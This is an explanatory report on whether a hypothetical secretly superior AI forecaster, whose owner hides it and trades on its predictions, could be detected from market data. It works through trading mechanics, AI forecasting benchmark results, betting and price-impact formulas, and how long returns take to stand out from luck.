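# Could a secretly superior AI forecaster be detected from market data?

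## What is a secretly superior AI forecaster, and why look for one in market data?

A secretly superior AI forecaster is a hypothetical AI system that predicts events and prices far more accurately than any person, team or rival system, and whose owner conceals it and trades on its predictions. The idea is part of a wider discussion of whether AI ability could make a large jump without the public knowing. A laboratory can keep a model off the internet and require its staff to keep the model secret. Trading is harder to hide, because every purchase needs a seller, leaves a record somewhere and tends to move a price. Market data are therefore one of the few places where an outsider might find evidence of such a system.

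A secretly superior AI forecaster is a system whose probabilities are reliably much closer to the truth than market prices across many subjects. It uses only information that anyone may lawfully use, such as company filings, news reports and past prices. Its owner keeps it secret and uses it to trade for profit instead of selling the forecasts. An AI that makes money by reacting to news a few microseconds early, spreading false rumours or breaking into a company's email does not qualify, since none of these requires better forecasting. The broader term "superior forecaster" covers any person or machine whose probabilities reliably beat the market price on lawful information.

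Detection can mean noticing that something in the market is unusual or recognising that an AI forecaster caused it, and these need different evidence. An exchange might notice a run of extraordinary profits without knowing whether an AI, a gifted team, a leak or luck produced it.

### One trade and its vocabulary

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a regulator approves a drug by June, and nothing otherwise. It trades at about 60 cents, which implies a probability of about 60 per cent. A superior forecaster studies the published trial results, estimates the probability at 75 per cent and decides to buy.

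The seller will often be a market maker, a firm that offers to buy from or sell to anyone. Here it buys at 59 cents, sells at 61 and earns the difference. Many of its customers trade for reasons unrelated to the drug's prospects, such as needing cash. Economists call this noise trading, and the market maker earns money from it. It loses money to informed traders, who know more about the contract's value than the price reflects. Since it cannot tell the two kinds of customer apart, it watches the order flow, the stream of buy and sell orders, and raises its price when buys outnumber sells.

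If every 2,000 contracts bought push the price up by one cent, the forecaster pays 61 cents each for the first 2,000, 62 cents for the next 2,000, and so on. After five orders it holds 10,000 contracts, bought at an average of 63 cents. The extra two cents a contract over the first price, $200 in all, are its price impact. If 75 per cent is the right probability, the contracts are worth $7,500 on average and cost $6,300, for an expected profit of $1,200. Each further order earns less, and at 75 cents there is no expected profit left to gain. By then the forecaster would have spent $18,900 to make an expected $2,100. The limit on how much money a strategy can use is called its capacity, and a cleverer forecaster could not raise it without finding other things to trade.

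The expected return on the $6,300 is 19 per cent. Part of any return may be compensation for bearing risk. People who hold shares, for example, expect to earn more than they would on cash because shares lose money in a general slump. Only the return beyond that compensation counts as an abnormal return, or alpha. A drug approval has little to do with slumps, so nearly all of the 19 per cent would be alpha. The forecaster gains $3,700 three times in four and otherwise loses the whole stake, so one trade proves almost nothing about its skill.

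Investors judge a longer record by its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above cash divided by the yearly volatility of that return. Ignoring interest, the ratio would be about 0.28 if the drug contract were the year's only bet. Splitting the same money across 100 unrelated bets of equal quality would raise it tenfold, to 2.8, because wins and losses partly cancel.

Accuracy has its own measure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened, with events that occur counted as 1 and those that do not as 0; lower is better. If the drug wins approval, the market's 60 per cent scores 0.16 and the forecaster's 75 per cent scores 0.0625. If it fails, they score 0.36 and 0.5625. In general, when an event has true probability *p*, a forecast of *q* has an expected score of

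*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

For the drug, the first term is 0.1875 for both the forecaster and the market. The second term is zero for the forecaster and 0.0225 for the market. A better forecaster can remove only the second term. The forecaster's buying also shrinks the market's error by moving the price from 60 cents towards 75. This improves what economists call price informativeness, which is how well today's prices predict later outcomes.

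Suppose a second buyer places the same five orders because a friend at the regulator has shown her the approval letter. Her purchase looks identical to the forecaster's in the order flow. Both are informed traders, but the forecaster has only read public documents better than other people, while the second buyer is an insider. Her advantage is material non-public information, meaning facts that are not yet public and would matter to a reasonable investor, and the law or a duty forbids her to trade on it.

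### Three signs and four observers

The drug trade leaves three kinds of trace. It makes money, so a long series of such trades would show up as abnormal returns. It consists of several purchases, which might form a pattern in the orders. It also moves the price closer to the true value, so prices in the markets where the forecaster trades might become unusually accurate. Each trace has innocent explanations. Some funds earn abnormal returns by luck, pension funds also split large purchases into smaller ones, and a price can become more accurate because a company has begun to publish more information.

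Different observers can see different parts of these traces. The public sees prices, trading volumes and whatever returns funds publish, and a private firm that trades only its owners' money may publish none. Counterparties, such as market makers and rival funds, know their own trades and can notice that they keep losing to certain orders or clients. An exchange sees every order it receives, including cancelled ones, and which member firm sent it, but not what the same owner does elsewhere. Regulators can combine records from several markets and demand the names behind accounts, but they need some reason to start looking. Anyone can therefore see accurate prices, but nobody can tell from the prices whose trades made them accurate, and few people can inspect the accounts that hold the profits.

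### Would the market give the secret away?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, argued in September 2024 that traders would be the first to learn of such a system, because their strategies would stop working. In March 2026, according to gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), he argued that the first laboratory to build a superhuman AI "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", because financial markets would be the easiest way to make money from it quickly. On this account, the owner would keep the system secret, but its rivals' losses would reveal it.

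*When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, by a writer who tracks start-ups building AI for hedge funds, takes a more sceptical view. The trading bots that people publicise have produced results indistinguishable from chance, and none in the writer's survey kept an edge when tested on fresh data. Professional quantitative funds leave many of their working techniques unpublished, and an outsider who built a successful system would soon learn that they could make more money by trading on it than by using it to gain followers. On this view, the public experiments are a biased sample because people with successful systems keep them private, so the failure of those experiments is little evidence about what private firms have achieved.

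The two positions concern different audiences, since a system could stay out of the news and still hurt rival traders enough for them to wonder why. The two sides disagree about whether those traders could identify the cause of their losses. A strategy can become less profitable because too many people copied it, because the rules changed or because markets grew calmer, and a trader who watches returns shrink does not see the cause. The system's owner can also give up some profit by trading less, which makes the system harder to detect. In support of Mollick's position, the largest profits require heavy trading, and the losers would have good reason to investigate. Neither side offers evidence from market data, so this report has to rely on evidence about other kinds of informed traders.

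### Where AI forecasting stands

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a superior AI forecaster. Several groups measure how far existing systems fall short by asking AI systems and people forecasting questions and waiting for the outcomes. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for a small group of people who proved skilled at prediction. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with 500 questions in each round. Half concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction platforms and mostly concern single events.

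In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. The paper cited guesses by the statistician Nate Silver that AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years and by the economist Tyler Cowen that it would take one or two.

Cowen was much closer. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each and combines forecasts from several models. Its comparison with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate,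 chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in 41 per cent of comparisons. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute interpreted the results as parity rather than a lead for AI.

ForecastBench scores accuracy on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. In October, Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster could score 68.9 by assigning a probability of 68.9 per cent to each event on a list of events that all then happened. Harford describes that score as a lot better than guesswork but a lot worse than omniscience.

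The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now face. The institute corrects for the difference with a statistical adjustment that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs, and that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute shares the objection about dates and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

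Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by comparing professionals and bots in the same season. In the latest results, published on 1 December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

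These results support the conclusion of *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. Alexander is more doubtful about conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, how likely is a stock market crash?" The specialists he consulted in November thought AI was still worse at these than superforecasters. Traders constantly face such questions when they must judge how one event would change the price of something else.

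### Matching people and beating prices

Matching the best human forecasters does not make an AI superior in the sense defined above, because to profit from a trade it must beat the market price, which already combines the views of many people. ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms come with a recent market price, which anyone can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries against that price in August. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few entries out of hundreds will look brilliant by luck.

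Two came close, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so arguably they can be judged without the correction. In that case, each shows some evidence of an edge (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). The test was also slightly stricter than it sounds. ForecastBench scores each answer against the market price on the day the answer is due, which is ten days more recent than the price in the question. A forecaster could therefore improve on the price it saw and still not be counted as beating the market.

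Cassi's estimated advantage in Brier score was 0.022, almost exactly the forecaster's advantage in the drug example. This does not show that Cassi can find 15-point errors in financial markets, because the plausible range ran from 0.0055 to 0.040 and most of the platforms that supply the questions trade in play money or do not trade at all. AI systems have done less well where serious money sets the price. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, partly because it relied on market-based trackers. According to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, the AIA Forecaster, which the hedge fund Bridgewater presented in November 2025, matched superforecasters but trailed the consensus in heavily traded prediction markets. Yet combining its forecast with the market price beat the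 price alone, so the system had found information that the price left out, which is a real but modest form of informed trading.

The supposed forecaster would have to be far more accurate than the superforecasters, who scored 68.9 on the index. An index score of 85, for example, corresponds to a Brier score of 0.0225, less than a quarter of the Brier score that 68.9 implies. It is disputed whether any system could reach that level using public information.

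### Is there a ceiling near human level?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI has little room to outperform trained people at forecasting. They say AI can far outperform people at chess because human limitations are severe there, whereas much of the error in forecasting comes from chance in the events themselves. They call this "irreducible error" and believe that trained people's error is already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Narayanan made a similar argument about work in general to the digital-rights group EFF. He said AI will not become much better than professionals at most tasks, because professionals are held back by the state of knowledge or a natural limit to performance, which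 faster computing does not remove.

In the formula for the Brier score, irreducible error is the first term, *p*(1 − *p*). For a fair coin it is 0.25, and no forecaster can lower it, however intelligent. For most events, though, *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. The drug's probability of approval may be 75 per cent given only the trial summary, and 95 per cent given also the full data and the regulator's treatment of forty similar drugs, all of which can be public. The disagreement is therefore about how much of today's uncertainty comes from chance and how much comes from public material that nobody has had time to read and combine.

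de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives reasons to suspect that a fair amount is unread. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, he had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, and has changed his mind. He describes Preseen's agent reading Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, he writes, a language model can do research that would take him a week. Some of the agents' remaining faults are also mundane, such as web pages they cannot open, which suggests that they have not reached their own limit.

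Repeated errors in the same direction also suggest that better forecasting is possible. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year, and it did. If the errors were random, they would include overestimates too. A better forecaster could correct a consistent bias, although some specialists deny that there is a pattern.

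AI's parity with superforecasters in 2026 does not show whether it is about to overtake them or has reached a ceiling, because either would have produced the same scores. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their forecasting prediction among those already falsified or soon to be. That is premature, since they predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people, and so far it has not. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July, Alexander (2026) concedes that he has found no decisive refutation of the ceiling argument and expects one or two more years of results to settle it.

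Even if forecasting accuracy has a ceiling, an AI could still profit. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At that price, an AI no better at forecasting than the best people can check hundreds of markets a week and bet wherever it finds an error. Founders of forecasting firms already report large trading gains. Such an AI would not be a superior forecaster, but a broker who saw only its account might have trouble distinguishing it from one.

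## How much money could a far better forecaster make?

A forecaster's profit depends on how wrong market prices are, how often it can find an error, and how much it can bet before its own trades correct the price. If its trades didn't move prices, a small sum could grow very quickly.

### Growth from repeated bets

Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and the event's true probability is 60 per cent. Someone who stakes their whole wealth on every such bet will soon lose it all, and someone who stakes a few cents will gain almost nothing. The Kelly criterion, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a true probability *p* and a market price *m*, the share of wealth to stake is

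(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

Here that is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20 per cent. A win then multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so the average growth rate per bet is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201,

or about 2 per cent. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000. The natural logarithm of that number is 10.95, and dividing it by the growth rate gives about 544 bets. The bets must be independent, and each must settle before the next, because the stake is a share of current wealth.

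*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company said his system had achieved this growth in seven months on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026), written by an investor in the company, identifies the founder as Theo Summer of Preseen and gives the final sum as roughly $1.9 million. Both figures come from people with a financial interest in Preseen. The growth is at least arithmetically possible, since 544 bets in seven months is only two or three a day.

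Price impact is a bigger obstacle. The first Kelly stake would be $7, but the last would be about $400,000, enough to move the price of many event contracts a long way. When the writer asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by 100,000 in another seven months and reach $200 billion, the founder said no, because his AI had already made the easy profits on Kalshi and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

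The Kelly stake also depends on the forecast being right. If the true probability in the example is 55 per cent instead of 60, each bet still has a positive expected profit, but staking 20 per cent of wealth produces no growth. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, simulated bets based on more than 94,000 forecasts by 18 AI models for events on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. Kelly betting did badly because the models' probabilities were often wrong. Betting in proportion to the gap between forecast and price did much better. In the simulation, where bets did not move prices, this rule earned 39 per cent on the money staked using forecasts from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29 per cent using those from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

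Their analysis also explains how accuracy and profit can come apart. If the forecast is *q* and the trader buys 2(*q* − *m*) contracts, the expected profit before price impact is

2(*q* − *m*)(*p* − *m*) = [(*m* − *p*)² − (*q* − *p*)²] + (*q* − *m*)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last part is the squared difference between the forecast and the price, which is never negative. A forecaster can therefore make money with a forecast worse than the price, if the forecast is on the same side of the price as the truth. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the price is 50 cents, the forecast is 90 per cent and the truth is 60 per cent. The forecast is three times as far from the truth as the price is, but every contract bought still earns 10 cents on average. A profitable account is therefore weak evidence that its owner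 forecasts better than the market.

### Many small edges

A forecaster can also earn steady profits by being slightly right very often. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold expressed the trade-off in what he called the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets a year).

The information ratio is the average yearly abnormal return divided by its volatility, like a Sharpe ratio that counts only abnormal return. Skill per bet is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which for even-money bets equals twice the win rate minus one.

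| Win rate | Skill per bet | Independent bets a year | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 10,000 | 20 |

A firm that wins 51 per cent of 10,000 bets has about the same ratio of return to risk as one that wins 60 per cent of 100. Someone who sees only the returns therefore cannot tell a very good forecaster from an ordinary one with many small edges.

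This result depends heavily on the bets being independent. If every pair of those 10,000 bets has a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because all of them do slightly worse when interest rates rise, they are equivalent to only about 99 independent bets. The 51 per cent firm's ratio then falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and adding more bets of the same kind would barely help. An AI that could forecast drug approvals, elections and harvests as well as share prices would have an advantage, because these outcomes are largely unrelated.

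### How price impact limits profit

Grinold's law gives the quality of a return but not the amount of money that can earn it. For that, the forecaster needs to know how far its trades will move prices. In the drug example the price rose by one cent for every 2,000 contracts, in a straight line. In share markets, impact rises more slowly as an order grows. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured it using eight years of records that covered every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They found that

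impact = *c* × *σ* × √(*Q* / *V*),

where *σ* is the share's daily volatility, *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the day's total trading volume. The constant *c* averaged 0.842. For a share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, buying 1 per cent of the day's volume would raise the price by about 0.17 per cent. Buying four times as much would only double the impact, to about 0.34 per cent.

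The evidence for the square root is unusually strong. Across 2,299 samples, each covering one stock in one half of the period, the measured exponent averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method. The main weakness is that Sato and Kanazawa identified large orders by grouping consecutive purchases by one trader, which may miss a buyer who mixes in some sales or waits for others to trade first.

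This law determines the best size for a trade. Suppose the forecaster expects a share to rise by a fraction *e*, its edge. As in the drug example, its average cost is lower than the final impact, and for a steady buyer it is two-thirds of that impact. If selling later costs the same again, the total cost per dollar is *kσ*√(*Q*/*V*), with *k* about 1.12. The expected profit is

*Q* × [*e* − *kσ*√(*Q*/*V*)].

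A larger order earns the edge on more money but pays a higher cost on every dollar. Setting the derivative with respect to *Q* to zero shows that profit peaks when trading costs consume exactly two-thirds of the edge. The best order size and the resulting profit are

*Q*\* = (4/9) × *V* × (*e* / *kσ*)²

profit = *Q*\* × *e* / 3 = (4/27) × *V* × *e*³ / (*kσ*)².

The best order size therefore grows with the square of the edge, and the expected profit with its cube. For a share that trades $500 million a day with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, a forecaster with an edge of 0.5 per cent should expect to make about $18,000 on a best order of about $11 million, or 2.2 per cent of the day's volume. With an edge of 1 per cent, the best order is about $44 million and the expected profit about $147,000. Doubling the edge multiplies the expected profit by eight, so a much better forecaster could earn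 far more than a slightly better one from the same markets.

If the forecaster had a 0.5 per cent edge in 100 such shares on each of 250 trading days, it would make about $460 million a year. With a 1 per cent edge, it would make about $3.7 billion. Both figures assume extraordinary skill, and the cube rule breaks down at larger edges. A 5 per cent edge would require an order more than twice the share's daily volume, far outside the range where the formula is useful.

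By the same formula, a forecaster that trades only a quarter of the most profitable size still earns half the maximum profit. Its cost per dollar traded falls from two-thirds of the edge to one-third, so it keeps twice as much profit on each dollar. In the example above, an owner who wanted to avoid attention could cut each order from $11 million to under $3 million and still make about $230 million a year.

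Limited capacity also makes a percentage return a poor measure of forecasting ability unless the amount invested is known. A small account can grow by thousands of per cent from pricing errors too small to matter to a large fund. Renaissance Technologies caps the size of its Medallion fund, so Medallion's returns should be considered alongside the amount invested, as should the 439 per cent return of the hedge fund Situational Awareness.

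On prediction markets, a forecaster can run out of sellers after spending very little. *From Forecasts to a Portfolio*, by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, describes buying contracts where the company's system disagreed with the market. The largest disagreement was 39 percentage points, on the number of SpaceX launches, but so few people were offering to sell that the company could spend only $60. On whether OpenAI would have the top-ranked model, the system's forecast was 85 per cent, while the market price implied 59 per cent. The company spent $4,167 on that contract, for an expected profit of about $1,800 if the forecast was right. A forecaster that looked only for the biggest errors would often find them in markets too small to make it much money.

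### Knowing the news without making money

So far the forecaster has known exactly what its information was worth, but real traders have to work that out, which is hard even with tomorrow's newspaper. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment in which the investors Victor Haghani and James White gave $50 each to 118 young adults with training in finance. The players saw front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with market prices blacked out, and could bet on US shares and government bonds. The experiment covered 15 days between 2008 and 2022, most of which had an employment report or a central bank announcement. Players could also use leverage, taking positions larger than their own capital.

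The players guessed the market's direction correctly 51.5 per cent of the time and gained an average of 3.2 per cent, which is statistically no different from breaking even. Nearly half lost money, and 16 per cent lost everything. One reason for the poor results was that markets often react to news in unexpected ways. Another was the size of the bets. On about 30 per cent of the days they traded, players took positions worth more than 20 times their capital, so a 5 per cent market move against them would have wiped them out. They also did not bet more when they were more likely to be right.

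Five veteran traders did much better with the same pages. They were right 63 per cent of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. None lost money, and their average gain was 130 per cent. Elm Wealth attributes most of the difference to the size of their bets, although the traders were also clearly better at predicting. Five hand-picked people are a small sample, and some may have remembered how markets moved on famous days. The $100 limit on payouts also lowered the students' average, since a fifth of them reached it. Even so, the experiment suggests that an AI good at predicting events may not automatically be good at trading. It would also need to predict how prices respond to events and judge how reliable its own predictions are.

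Foreseeing prices themselves removes the first difficulty, but an investor can still suffer large losses along the way. In Alpha Architect's *Even God Would Get Fired as an Active Investor*, the fund manager Wesley Gray imagined an investor who knew the next five years' return on each of the 500 largest US companies and bought the future winners. According to Moontower Meta's *The “world’s worst time traveler” investing style*, that portfolio grew by 29 per cent a year but at one point fell 76 per cent from its peak. The investor did not know how prices would move within the five years. A fund that had borrowed a third of its own capital at the peak would have lost everything before the forecasts came true, and outside investors might well have withdrawn their money long before that.

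Both cases reduce what a superior forecaster would earn, but how much depends on the system. An AI that makes many short-term forecasts can spread its risk and learn quickly whether its confidence is justified. An AI that is excellent at five-year forecasts but ordinary at one-month forecasts might have an unremarkable trading record for a long time.

### What is there to find in public data?

A superior forecaster can make money only if prices leave out something that public information reveals. One estimate of how much they leave out comes from a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have done on past data. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes how Ed deHaan of Stanford and his colleagues trained a system on market data from 1980 to 1990, using 170 public variables such as company size, interest rates and the tone of company filings. In the simulation,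 the system then adjusted the portfolios of about 3,300 US mutual funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020, while keeping each fund's risk roughly the same.

The human managers had earned an average of $2.8 million a quarter in abnormal returns. The system's changes added $17.1 million a quarter, and it beat 93 per cent of the managers. It relied mostly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume, but combined them in complex ways. DeHaan thinks investors had left much of the public information unused because it takes a lot of work to process, even though it is free to obtain.

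This money was made only in a simulation, which in effect sent a modern system back to 1990 and gave it to one fund at a time, with no rivals using the same methods. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, says much of the advantage would disappear if every investor had the tool. The study is good evidence that a lot of public information was missing from past prices, but weaker evidence about how much is missing now.

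Language models are harder to test on past data because they may remember what happened. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. Small errors in timing can also create false profits. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings headlines and bet against them after bad ones. The rule appeared to earn 0.32 per cent a trade when the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, but many of the headlines had come out after the market closed. When the simulation delayed each trade until the news was public, the rule lost 0.067 per cent a trade.

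With these errors removed, the results were poor. Wang ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times on US shares in 2020, 2022 and 2026. No run had a statistically significant abnormal return, and the average was −2.3 per cent a year. The models favoured companies with good news, but did just as well when Wang removed the headlines. Wang did not test the strongest models available, so these results are evidence about ordinary systems and only weak evidence about what a secret one could do.

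Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten leading models on large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026. They hid the companies' names and the dates to keep the models from relying on memory. Five of the ten beat the market index, and the best gained 85 per cent while the index gained 37 per cent. Almost all of these gains came from holding shares in a rising market and from favouring types of share that happened to do well. With these effects subtracted, the best model's stock selection added 0.2 per cent over the whole period, and the other nine models' selection lost money. The test gave the models only prices and trading volumes, so they could not profit from written information.

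QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) reports a more favourable result, which is affected by a similar confusion. Steven Edwards asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick shares as 100 different imaginary investors, and tested the most popular picks on the period after the model's training data ended. They returned 29.5 per cent a year, against 15.3 per cent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. But a single plain request produced 92 per cent of the same picks, and the shares were mostly those with the most media coverage. Edwards concluded that the portfolio had probably benefited from a boom in large technology companies.

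The best result comes from the test that most resembles what a superior forecaster would do. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026), an AI model searched the web and rated about 1,000 large US companies before each trading day from April 2025 to January 2026. Chen and Pu collected the ratings before the outcomes existed, so the model could not have remembered the outcomes. A portfolio of the 20 top-rated shares would have gained about 50 per cent, against 26 per cent for the market. The model could not identify losers, since its lowest-rated shares did no worse than average.

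This result warrants caution because the portfolio was hypothetical and covered only nine months. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives an abnormal return of 0.184 per cent a day and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, while its tables give 0.334 per cent and 3.23. Even the lower figures would be exceptional for a fund.

A far better forecaster would not necessarily make its owner very rich. The typical company in the sample trades $365 million a day, and daily volatility across the sample is about 3 per cent. If the edge is 0.184 per cent, the sizing formula gives a best order of about $480,000, with an expected profit of about $300. Twenty such trades a day would earn about $1.5 million a year. The true figure could be several times higher, because the model tended to pick larger companies and about 40 per cent of its picks stayed the same from one day to the next. That would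 still be tiny for a market of this size, and the owner could easily hide it.

### Profits with real money

Reports of actual trading are much rarer than simulations, and the largest specific sum in them is Preseen's $2 million. Gu and colleagues ran a small public test in April and May 2026, in which Google's Gemini 3 started with $200 and traded on Kalshi every two hours. After 26 days it had $360.67, a gain of 80 per cent after fees. Much of that came from a few lucky bets, since the gain falls to 24 per cent without the three best and three worst trades. The researchers present the test as a check that their betting rule could remain profitable after real trading costs, and it is too short to establish skill.

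FutureSearch makes the boldest claim about the stock market. When it described its prediction-market portfolio, it did not yet know whether its forecasts would make a profit. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the company later said it was beating the stock market by 25 per cent with a market-neutral portfolio, one whose holdings offset each other so that general market moves have little effect. The essay's writer believed the claim but allowed that it could be luck. The essay does not give the amount invested or the length of the record, so readers cannot tell whether the strategy has earned thousands of dollars or millions, or whether it would still work with more money.

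## How long would it take for its returns to stand out from luck?

Nobody can judge FutureSearch's reported 25 per cent lead over the stock market without knowing how long it took and how much the returns varied along the way. Statisticians combine these facts in the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error, the amount by which chance typically moves an average. If yearly returns above cash average *m* with a volatility of *s*, their average over *T* years has a standard error of *s*/√*T*. Therefore

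*t* = *m* / (*s* / √*T*) = Sharpe ratio × √(years observed).

For a fund that holds shares, the same formula works with abnormal returns and the information ratio. In both cases the true ratio is unknown. Benhamou (2018) points out in *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* that funds must estimate both the average return and the volatility from their own records, so every published Sharpe ratio contains statistical error.

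A fund without skill gets a t-statistic above 3 about once in 740 tries, and above 5 about once in 3.5 million. The table shows how long a skilled fund would need to reach those levels.

| True Sharpe ratio | Expected t reaches 3 | Expected t reaches 5 | 90% chance of a t above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years | 25 years | 39 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 6.3 years | 9.9 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |
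| 20 | 8 days | 23 days | 36 days |

The times in the last column are longer because bad luck pushes half of all records below their expected t. The imaginary firm that wins 60 per cent of 10,000 independent bets a year has a ratio of 20. It would reach a t of 5 after about 625 bets, while a firm that wins 51 per cent would need 62,500. So if a forecaster were far better than the market across many unrelated subjects, anyone who could see its returns would be able to distinguish them from luck within weeks.

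Looking at returns more often does not by itself shorten the wait. Gundersen (2022) explains in *The Sharpe Ratio* that analysts convert a daily Sharpe ratio to a yearly one by multiplying it by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year. The smaller daily ratio exactly offsets the gain from having more observations. Daily data do give a better estimate of volatility, which makes it less likely that a fund without skill will look skilled. Such a fund has a 0.6 per cent chance of a t above 3 with 12 monthly returns, but only about a 0.15 per cent chance with 252 daily returns.

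More independent bets per year shorten the wait because they raise the Sharpe ratio. The forecaster in the drug example would need well over 100 such trades for an expected t-statistic of 3. That would take more than a century at one trade a year, or 14 months at 100 a year.

### Ten thousand candidates

An investigator who does not know which fund to suspect has to test them all. Among 10,000 funds without skill, about 13 will have a t-statistic above 3, however long their records are. If the investigator finds 14 such funds, a superior forecaster may be running one of them, but the investigator cannot tell from the returns which one, or whether there is one.

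Raising the bar to 5 cuts the chance that even one of the 10,000 passes by luck to about 0.3 per cent. At a Sharpe ratio of 2, it also lengthens the expected wait from just over two years to more than six. An investigator willing to accept a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm could set the bar at about 4.4, which takes just under five years. Someone who already suspected one particular firm could use the lower bar of 3, provided the suspicion did not come from the firm's returns.

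### How a record can mislead

These calculations assume that returns roughly follow a bell curve, that one month's return doesn't help predict the next, and that the record is complete. Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, often break all three assumptions. Lopez de Prado (2017) warns that their Sharpe ratios are typically inflated and that any estimate should allow for the shape of the return distribution.

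The usual correction, which Portfolio Optimizer's *The Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio* sets out, uses two measures of shape. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is higher when extreme returns of either kind are more common. For a Sharpe ratio *S* per period and *n* periods,

standard error of *S* = √[(1 − *S* × skewness + (kurtosis − 1) × *S*² / 4) / *n*].

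A yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 is a monthly ratio of about 0.58. If returns follow a bell curve (skewness 0, kurtosis 3), the numerator above *n* is 1.17. It rises to 3.90 with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 15, so the fund needs more than three times as many months of data to estimate its Sharpe ratio with the same precision.

The correction fails when the large loss has not happened yet. Suppose a fund sells insurance against market crashes. It gains about 1 per cent in each ordinary month, give or take half a per cent, and loses 59 per cent in a crash, which has a one in 60 chance of happening each month. Its expected return is zero. Yet 55 per cent of such funds will get through their first three years without a crash, and a typical survivor will have a t of about 12. The survivor's returns will also look like a bell curve, so the formula will make no correction. An investigator would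 have to see what the fund holds to tell it from a superb forecaster.

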